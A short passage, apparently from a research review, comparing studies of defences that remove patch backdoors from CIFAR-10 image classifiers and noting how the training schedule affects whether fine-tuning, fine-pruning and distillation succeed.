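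Comparisons between studies are less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy loss for the two-network defence of Zhu and colleagues is 0.3 points smaller than ASD's, but its final accuracy is 0.8 points higher. The two margins differ because Zhu and colleagues' undefended networks were more accurate.

The undefended model's training can also affect whether a defence removes the backdoor at all. In Xu and colleagues' runs, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation removed the patch backdoor in all 33 cases with the working learning-rate schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the schedule that never reduces the rate. Such differences may help explain why Gao and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues found opposite results for fine-pruning, although neither group tested the effect of the training schedule.
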